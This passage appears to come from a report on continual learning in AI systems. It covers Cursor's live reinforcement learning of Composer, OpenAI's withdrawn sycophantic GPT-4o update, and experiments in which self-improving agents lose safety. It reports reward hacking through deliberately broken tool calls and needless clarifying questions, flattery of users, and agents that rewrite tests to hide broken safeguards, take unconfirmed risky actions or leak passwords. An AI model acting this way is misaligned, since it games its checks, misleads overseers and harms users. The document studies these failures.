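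The need for fresh data also limits how slow the feedback can be. Cursor currently gets user feedback within about an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. As agents take on jobs lasting several hours, feedback on each job arrives later, and Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again. That would leave more time to test each version, although extra testing time would not be Cursor's reason for the change.

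### What the A/B test measured

Cursor measured the effect of real-time RL on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

These are probably relative changes, and if so, they are modest. For example, if 800 of every 1,000 edits persisted before, about 818 would persist afterwards, and 100 dissatisfied messages would fall to 97. Given Cursor's traffic, that is still a lot of edits. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how precise the figures are.

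The test is good evidence that users reacted better to the new version, but weaker evidence that the code was better. An edit may persist because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it closely. A model can also answer faster by checking less of its own work. The first two measures probably resemble the reward, which would mean Cursor judged the new version by much the same measures it had been trained to improve. Having experienced programmers review a sample of the edits, without knowing which version wrote them, would have been a more independent check.

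### A broken tool call that cost nothing

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal in a way that defeats its purpose. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer, and both began with something the reward didn't count.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the right format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. A discarded example does not change the weights, so in effect it receives a reward of zero, which is better than the penalty for failing. As a result, Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

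Invented numbers make the incentive plain. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer succeeds on 20% of hard tasks. The expected rewards on a hard task are:

- Genuine attempt: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6
- Broken call, discarded: 0
- Broken call, counted as a failure: −1

While Cursor discarded broken calls, breaking the call beat trying. Once it counted them, trying was better again.

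The scores would have looked excellent in the meantime. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 50 hard and 50 easy, and the model succeeds on 90% of the easy ones. If it tries every task and solves 55, its average score is 0.1. If it makes a broken tool call on every hard task, it solves only 45, but its average score rises to 0.8 because the trainer receives only the easy tasks.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed it. It could have shown up in the monitoring that Heule and Katz describe, which sorts tool errors by cause and alerts staff when errors rise well above the usual level for a given tool and model.

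### Questions in place of edits

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so asking a question instead left no edit to penalise. This hack was harder to recognise because each question, taken alone, looked considerate.

Cursor wants Composer to ask some clarifying questions, as a good programmer would before rewriting half a project based on an ambiguous request. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works because making a suggestion earns a higher expected reward once it is likely enough to succeed. In Composer's reward, a quirk that Jackson and colleagues don't spell out meant that the incentive never shifted back towards editing. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply.

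Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. They haven't published the new formula. A reviewer reading single conversations could easily have missed the problem, since any one question may be reasonable. Finding it required plotting the editing rate over many conversations.

### Faults that users do not see

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can contain a flaw, but they argue that cheating is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want working code and object when they don't get it, so their complaints can alert developers to the flaw the model exploited.

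Some cheats are possible only because a simulated task has a hidden answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a project. On one task, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered the deleted function's signature from it. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. A user's real request has no deleted answer to recover. Users also notice quickly if a program won't start or the agent has edited the wrong file.

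The same examples weaken the contrast, though. Cursor found the cheats in simulation with AI monitoring tools, and the clarifying questions in live training through monitoring too. Neither account mentions user complaints. The broken calls also show that a user's annoyance doesn't help if the pipeline discards the example.

The argument fails for faults users don't see. Suppose Composer writes a login form that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The form works when the programmer tries it, the edit stays in the project, and the programmer moves on. This counts as a success by the measures Heule and Katz describe, even though an attacker could type a command into the form months later and copy the database.

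Training could even favour the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users keep 90% of secure versions and 92% of insecure ones, because the insecure code is shorter. If one user in a hundred spots the flaw in time and removes it, the insecure version still persists about 91% of the time, more often than the secure one. Nobody has shown that Composer's code became less secure, but the reward as Cursor describes it contains nothing that would obviously prevent this.

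Waiting longer to judge the model's output would help only partly. At one version every five hours, a flaw discovered after 30 days comes from a model 144 versions back, so the data is badly off-policy. The method needs fresh data, which biases it towards consequences that appear within hours, and security flaws and unmaintainable code usually take longer to show up.

Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it produces a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, and like the acceptance rates in the previous section, it doesn't account for harm to anyone who isn't a user.

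Tests before release could cover some of the gap. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate tests for ambiguous requests, following instructions, editing when the user only asked a question, code quality, and handling interruptions. It lists no separate test for security, although the code quality graders may catch some security flaws.

### Who approves what

People design the rewards for this loop, choose the tests, read the monitors and repair the reward when behaviour goes wrong. During Composer 2's simulated training, for example, staff saw the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal and none of its other tools. They can add rewards to discourage such habits, but only once somebody notices the odd pattern, usually after training has already strengthened it.

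Users can reject an edit, undo it or interrupt the agent, which gives them real control over their own projects. But they judge one edit at a time and cannot see how the model is changing. Their reactions train the next version, even though they make no decision about it.

Nobody approves the individual adjustments to the weights, because there are far too many. In the published account, no named person signs off each checkpoint either. Cursor releases a version if its test results are good, so approval depends mostly on the tests, and the previous section showed how many trials it takes to rule out even one rare failure. Jackson and colleagues don't describe how Cursor withdraws a bad checkpoint.

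Cursor is automating more of the supervision. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes a team working to automate how it launches, reviews and monitors training runs. Agents message or page a researcher when something breaks. Robinson also describes smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 that judge answers and supply rewards. This automation saves labour, but a judge derived from the model it grades may miss the same errors.

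### Composer after March 2026

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. The announcement describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and a more precise way to correct local mistakes. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainers insert a reminder of the available tools at that point and see how the model's probabilities shift. They then train the model, without the reminder, towards the shifted probabilities for that turn only. This method suits faults like a bad tool call, which barely affects the final reward when the model also makes hundreds of good calls.

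In July, Cursor introduced a larger model, trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of programmers working with agents. Cursor disclosed in a footnote that an earlier copy of its code had accidentally entered the training data. Many CursorBench tasks are drawn from that code, so the new model had an unfair advantage on the benchmark, though Cursor could not say how large. The company removed the code from the data for future models. This kind of mistake is worrying because Composer's retraining loop relies on CursorBench to stop regressions, and a contaminated test can pass a version that has become worse.

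SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*). That month, Cursor still recommended Composer for everyday coding and denied that it was retiring the model (Cursor, *Grok 4.6*). By the end of November, the Cursor product had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Cursor's public statements since March don't make clear whether it still updates Composer every few hours or has gone back to slower releases. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention real-time RL, and neither does Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which describes a longer training run on problems that take many hours. Robinson's talk mentions user feedback and A/B tests of checkpoints, but mainly as a guide to better tests and harder training tasks.

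## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that had to be withdrawn

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then took it down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. How much Tay learned from its users is unclear, though people often cite it as a system that users taught to misbehave. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from conversations and would also repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) blamed the worst posts on that command. The blogger first assumed that the repeated text also entered Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence that Tay had reused it. However, Tay also gave some offensive replies without the command. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer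 scientist Kristian Hammond doubted that "learning" was the right word for a program that cut up and reassembled strings of words. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, did count Tay as learning software, and argued that Microsoft's staff should have monitored it closely during its first day.

Nine years later, users' reactions helped make a far more capable chatbot worse, although nobody was attacking it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential.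 More seriously, the update encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations, first the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison had found the first one thin. He compared the second to the report engineers write after an outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality (Willison, 2025).

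### What the update combined

GPT-4o had received five major updates in the year since its launch, so it changed much less often than Cursor's Composer, which got a new version every few hours. For each update, OpenAI trains the model on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include correctness, safety, whether users like the response, and compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Teams test many small changes separately and then combine them.

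The April update combined several changes, including changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified formula shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

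Here w is the weight on users' approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer gets a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer until w exceeds 3/7 (about 43%). If two teams each propose a change that raises w from 0 to 25%, both will find that the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.60. With both changes in place, w is 50%, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

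The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably mattered most, but the evidence for this is incomplete. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Retraining the same update without the thumbs data would test this directly, but neither account describes such a test.

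ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it use details from a person's earlier conversations, may have added to the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. One plausible reason is that a model with notes on someone's hopes and grievances has more to agree with. If so, tests that don't include a user's history would miss the effect.

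### From release to rollback

OpenAI gives days but few clock times, so the durations here are approximate.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the release. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release was complete. Chief executive Sam Altman announced improved "intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Users complained publicly while staff monitored usage and feedback. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. |
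| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Changing it requires no training, so it was a useful first response, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as having a more limited effect on a model than further training. The faulty version was in full use for about three days before OpenAI began to replace it, and OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to repair it.

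### Why the checks passed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline tests, in which the model answers a fixed set of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. It also runs safety tests, which can block a launch. These mostly covered harm by malicious users, rather than harm to ordinary users whom ChatGPT flatters into bad decisions. The April update did well on the offline tests, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

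OpenAI then tried the update on a small share of users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of several candidate versions, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the test measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. So, as with Composer, the result was little independent evidence that the model was better.

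In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought the update felt slightly off.

Sources differ on how clearly testers and staff identified the problem before release. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, OpenAI had already found the fault but had no procedure that required anyone to act on it.

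### Which human judgement counts

Before the update's release, test users liked it but some expert testers didn't. Managers sided with the users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The decision to launch was understandable. Test users far outnumbered expert testers, and ChatGPT is meant for its users. A company would also release very little if it cancelled every launch that made someone uneasy, and it is easy to dismiss a staff member's complaint about tone as personal taste.

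However, a large sample reduces only random error. If people tend to like flattery, collecting more ratings just measures the same bias more precisely. Because users rate single responses, they can also miss that a model praises everything, which a tester can notice after days of using it.

Another invented example shows why a vague warning can deserve more weight than a clear success. Suppose 10 updates in 100 have a serious fault in their behaviour, and test users approve 90% of updates whether they are faulty or not, so their approval leaves the risk at 10%. Expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, which makes 6 faulty updates and 18 sound ones. Their unease is wrong three times out of four, but an update that prompts it has a 25% chance of being faulty. Delaying the launch then makes sense if a bad release would do more than four times as much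 harm as the delay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the harm from another week of testing seems small by comparison.

Nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers are right, so the real numbers could support the managers' judgement more than these do. The managers also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for the ChatGPT team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

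### What the rollback restored

OpenAI recovered quickly because it had kept the earlier version and runs ChatGPT on servers it controls, so users didn't have to install anything. Replacing the first Epic sepsis model, which hospitals had installed separately, was much slower. Restoring a stored version also works for a faulty network configuration, as in the Cloudflare case below.

But Barez's worry about finding the last good checkpoint came up in practice, because it was not clear that the restored version was good. That version was a late-March update known internally as GG, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Personality and ability had changed together in the same weights, so a rollback could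 not undo the change in personality and keep the gains in ability.

A rollback also could not undo what users had already done on ChatGPT's advice. Anyone who had quit a job or confronted a relative still faced the consequences. OpenAI acknowledged that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The cases span months and several versions, so their number does not measure the harm done by the April update. But they suggest that returning to the earlier version, GG, did not end the danger.

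Some users had also grown attached to the model's warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, these users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

### Promises and later releases

In its second account, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
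- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests within months. For GPT-5, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, the rate of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

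This is good evidence of a large improvement, although OpenAI had trained the model to do well on this kind of score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that penalising flattery people can detect teaches a model to flatter them in ways they don't notice. It also accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term.

 

OpenAI also widened its tests in October 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and reported that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

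Commercial pressure continued. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI had promised this in its first account, but it lets people who want a flattering chatbot move closer to one.

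In August 2026, another update to ChatGPT's default models put OpenAI's promise to block launches to a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

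This resembles April 2025, since OpenAI again gave more weight to a good result from live users than to a warning from another test. But this time the live trial checked for harmful responses as well as user satisfaction, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI published the bad result. Still, conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so a live trial has to be very large to detect an increase in bad replies. OpenAI had promised to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good, but it did not block this one.

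The same document is partial evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to announce small updates, because it covers a routine change of default model and openly reports the regression. But it has no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents this mainly as a response to the model's hacking abilities, so the requirement is only indirect evidence that a bad personality would now stop a launch.

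Outside researchers have found that sycophancy persists across the industry. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared models' replies to people describing conflicts at work and in private life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. Many models flattered people more about private conflicts than about conflicts at work.

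Such rankings depend on how researchers run the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between the chat products people use and the programming interfaces through which researchers often test the same models. One of its measures presents a quarrel from each side in turn to see whether the model sides with whoever is telling the story. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined a benchmark that measures whether models give in when a user objects to their answer. Small details of the wording, such as where the instruction on answer format appeared, changed how often models gave in and can change which of two models looks worse. However, every model in the study gave in to some weak objections and some strong ones.

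## Agents that learn from their own experience: experiments on lost safety

OpenAI and Cursor changed their models by training them. An AI agent, which uses tools over many steps, can also learn by saving notes and small programs or rewriting its own instructions, while its weights stay fixed. *CLIN* (2023), an early agent of this kind, kept improving over repeated attempts at simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. It scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an older agent that also reviewed its attempts.

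Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether agents that learn from their own experience stay safe as they learn. Most of the agents became less safe, even when they had learned only from harmless tasks.

### How one refund becomes a habit

In a hypothetical example, customers rate each conversation with a customer-service agent from one to five stars. One customer demands a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. The agent grants it, the customer gives five stars, and the agent stores a record of the complaint, the action and the rating.

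The next day someone complains about a late parcel. Software searches the store for similar cases and adds the closest three to the model's prompt:

answer = model(task + retrieved memories)

The model is the same as yesterday, but it now reads that an apology earned three stars and a refund earned five. It offers a refund, although the customer only asked where the parcel was. That also earns five stars, and the agent stores the case. Later searches are more likely to find a refund, and nothing discourages the agent from offering more, since the ratings don't account for what refunds cost the shop.

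In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a service agent like this for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. A single conversation seems to have been enough to cause the change, though this was one simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and ten questions are a coarse measure.

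### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that becomes harmful without anyone intending it. They looked for it in an agent's memory, tools, workflow (how the agent divides up a job and combines the results) and weights. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their figures are best treated as historical.

Refusals fell most when an agent used memories of its earlier work. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing software and summarised its successful strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

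They also gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases by repeating what had scored well before. Without the records, they never did. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the result shows that models follow a misleading pattern when they see one, but not how often real memories contain one.

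To test how agents create and reuse tools, the team gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could save the program it wrote. The second posed a risk, such as an archive with a file path crafted to reach system files. Agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some of the saved programs had a security flaw. Others were sound, but the agent skipped a necessary check when it reused them. Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When the team hid malicious code in copies of popular projects from GitHub, a site for sharing software, the highest rejection rate among six models was only 7.28%.

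In the workflow experiment, a change that looked harmless cut a coding agent's refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. An optimiser rearranged the agent's steps over 20 iterations, scoring each version only on how well it programmed. The winning version wrote three answers independently and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a request for malicious software can do more damage.

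Finally, the team tested models that had changed their own weights by training on tasks they set themselves, and all of them became less safe. In the models the team followed over time, safety declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly as it did in the refund agent. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites. The training data contained nothing openly harmful, which fits the earlier account of catastrophic forgetting.

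Shao and colleagues tried some simple repairs. Telling the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, and a similar instruction cut misguided choices in the four-industry test from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder in the combining step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. None of these repairs brought the agent back to its original level. Asking agents to check outside code before adopting it produced the biggest improvement, raising Qwen3-235B's rejections of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69%, though it still accepted almost a third of them. The team also suggested scanning new tools for flaws and having another model recheck them at each reuse, but did not test this.

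### Ruling out other explanations

Memories make the prompt longer, and long prompts can distract a model from its safety instructions. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompt length explains the loss of safety, and found that it had little effect compared with the content of the memories. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web tasks with no memories, 51% with memories from harmless tasks, and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17%, 22% and 17%.

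An agent's records of successful tasks mostly describe how to get things done, and an agent that has only had harmless tasks has no records of stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more of these records at once made GPT-4o less safe, even though each record was harmless. Adding records of refusals made the agent safer, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

That drawback may be avoidable. *Membrane* (2026) gives a memory to a separate guard, a program that screens requests. Switching the memory on cut false refusals by more than 40% on two outside test sets, while the guard still blocked about 90% of harmful requests. The guard only judges requests, though, so its memory isn't full of advice on finishing tasks.

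Measuring how risk grows over months is harder, because the work changes too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on messages from the energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Violations accumulated even for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved a read-only copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 questions.

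Even when the questions stayed the same, violations caused by memory tended to rise. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violation rates reached roughly 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent exchanges. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause violations, so ordinary users would see lower rates. They also planted passwords in the files of agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. As an agent's number of harmless, unrelated notes grew, it more often exposed a password while following a workflow it had saved earlier, and no agent ever pointed out the problem.

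### Newer models and their own notes

The most demanding test so far is in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers had agents write their own notes during harmless work and then gave them a different kind of task.

In one experiment, a user asked for a minor chore, such as deleting some test results, and told the agent there was no need to check first. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, a user asked it to cancel a home-care visit because family would be there. According to the file, the visit included eye drops and the son had no training. The agent raised this in all ten trials without the note, but in all ten trials with the note it cancelled the visit without comment.

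In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests, which was the right fix because the code was correct. Then they encountered a correct test that was failing because a safeguard was broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents should have left the test failing and reported the fault, but many rewrote the test to accept the fault.

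| Model | Unsafe everyday actions, no memory | With own notes | Safeguard faults hidden, no memory | With own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 11.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 12.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, was affected least. Its low figure for hidden faults is partly due to a safety filter that ended 39% of the sessions in that test, but the figure is still only 8.7% when those sessions are excluded. Other results in the study suggest that better models will not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 hid 36% of faults without memory and 96% with it. On a set of programming tasks that can only be passed by cheating, the test-repair notes raised cheating by 4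 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points for the more capable Opus 4.8.

Liang and colleagues chose tasks where the notes would mislead the agents, so these figures measure how susceptible the agents are, not how often a deployed agent goes wrong.

Much of the harm arises when the agent writes the note. Of 599 notes about permission, 93% were broader than what the user had said. Giving Sonnet 5 the full record of its test repairs instead of its own notes cut hidden faults from 82.3% to 0.8%. But in the everyday tasks, full records misled Opus 4.8 about as often as its notes did.

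### Learning new things and keeping old ones

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a separate memory only moves the conflict between old and new learning that causes catastrophic forgetting. Writing a new note doesn't erase an old one, but the two compete for a place in the prompt, and an agent that saves everything soon has duplicates and contradictions to search through.

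Continual Learning Bench, the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues mentioned earlier, measures this with a score called gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 on fresh tasks and 0.55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best of twelve systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the prompt, reached 25.4%.

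Keeping old lessons can hurt an agent's performance when its task changes. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. Asawa and colleagues split the gain from learning into two parts around such changes. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when only old lessons can help, and plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Systems that kept a running history adapted fastest, but GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on the first problem after a change.

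The benchmark's evidence against dedicated memory systems is weaker than its headline result suggests. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves short memories, gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for keeping the full history in the prompt. The task sequences are also short, with at most 90 problems, whereas an agent that works for a year can't fit everything in its prompt and will have to select or summarise.

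The order of tasks also affects the result. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built task sequences in which earlier solutions, evidence or procedures were useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that had no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new things on the connected sequences, but barely differed on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A company that tests a memory system only on closely related jobs could easily miss these problems.

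*SCLATE* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Over 346 rounds, all ten models did better with every memory system tested than with no memory. But adding a specialised memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

These benchmarks reward success at the task. An agent that saved time by dropping a safety check could do well on all of them.

### Removing a bad memory

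Staff can find and delete the record of the unreasonable refund, but that may not repair the refund agent. By then, the agent may have stored twenty more refunds, summarised them as a rule, and written a small program that offers refunds automatically. Deleting the original record leaves all of these in place.

Faults are especially hard to trace when a memory system summarises what it reads. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a memory system read emails saying that one employee would get £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and summarised these amounts as a range for European staff. The agent then promised a third employee £20,000. No email contained that figure, so searching the emails for it would not reveal the fault.

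To trace such effects, the software has to record the person and task each memory came from, and which older memories were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Staff can then list everything that might depend on a bad memory. The list will be too long, since a memory can be in the prompt without influencing anything. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, recommends dividing memory into modules so that an update affects few unrelated answers, which should also keep the list shorter.

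A record of where each memory came from matters even more when someone may have planted a memory on purpose, for example through a document the agent read. In *evaluating memory in production agents*, a test by Letta, which sells agent memory, Claude Sonnet 5 found a standing instruction in its own memory and deleted it because it looked like an attack. With a trustworthy record of who wrote the instruction, the model wouldn't have had to guess.

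Reviewing memories before the agent saves them would catch obvious attacks and some careless notes, but it is a weak defence against notes that look harmless. Liang and colleagues found that notes rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. They conclude that developers have to test how an agent behaves with a note as well as read it. They also suggest storing each permission with its scope and asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They have not tested either idea, but asking the user would have stopped the agent from cancelling the care visit.

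Expiry dates limit how much an agent accumulates. The memory that kept only recent exchanges had low violation rates, which suggests that this limit helps, but expiry also discards useful old lessons. It does not address new mistakes either, and Sonnet 5 already hid 54.2% of faults after a single test-repair session.

Snapshots, which are saved copies of the whole memory, are probably the most useful defence, because they work even when nobody knows which memory is at fault. Operators can put a fixed set of questions to each snapshot, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and restore the last one that passes. For the refund agent, tested every ten rounds, that would have meant returning to round 50 and losing ten rounds of experience. This method works only if at least one of the questions reveals the fault. Software can also check memories when the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues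 built a monitor that caught at least 97% of violations before the agent answered, but its scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false.

### Removing a bad weight update

Developers cannot simply delete a harmful lesson from a model's weights, because the weights do not store it as a separate entry. They can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this discards good learning along with bad. To keep the good learning, they have to retrain from the checkpoint without the harmful data, if someone can identify that data.

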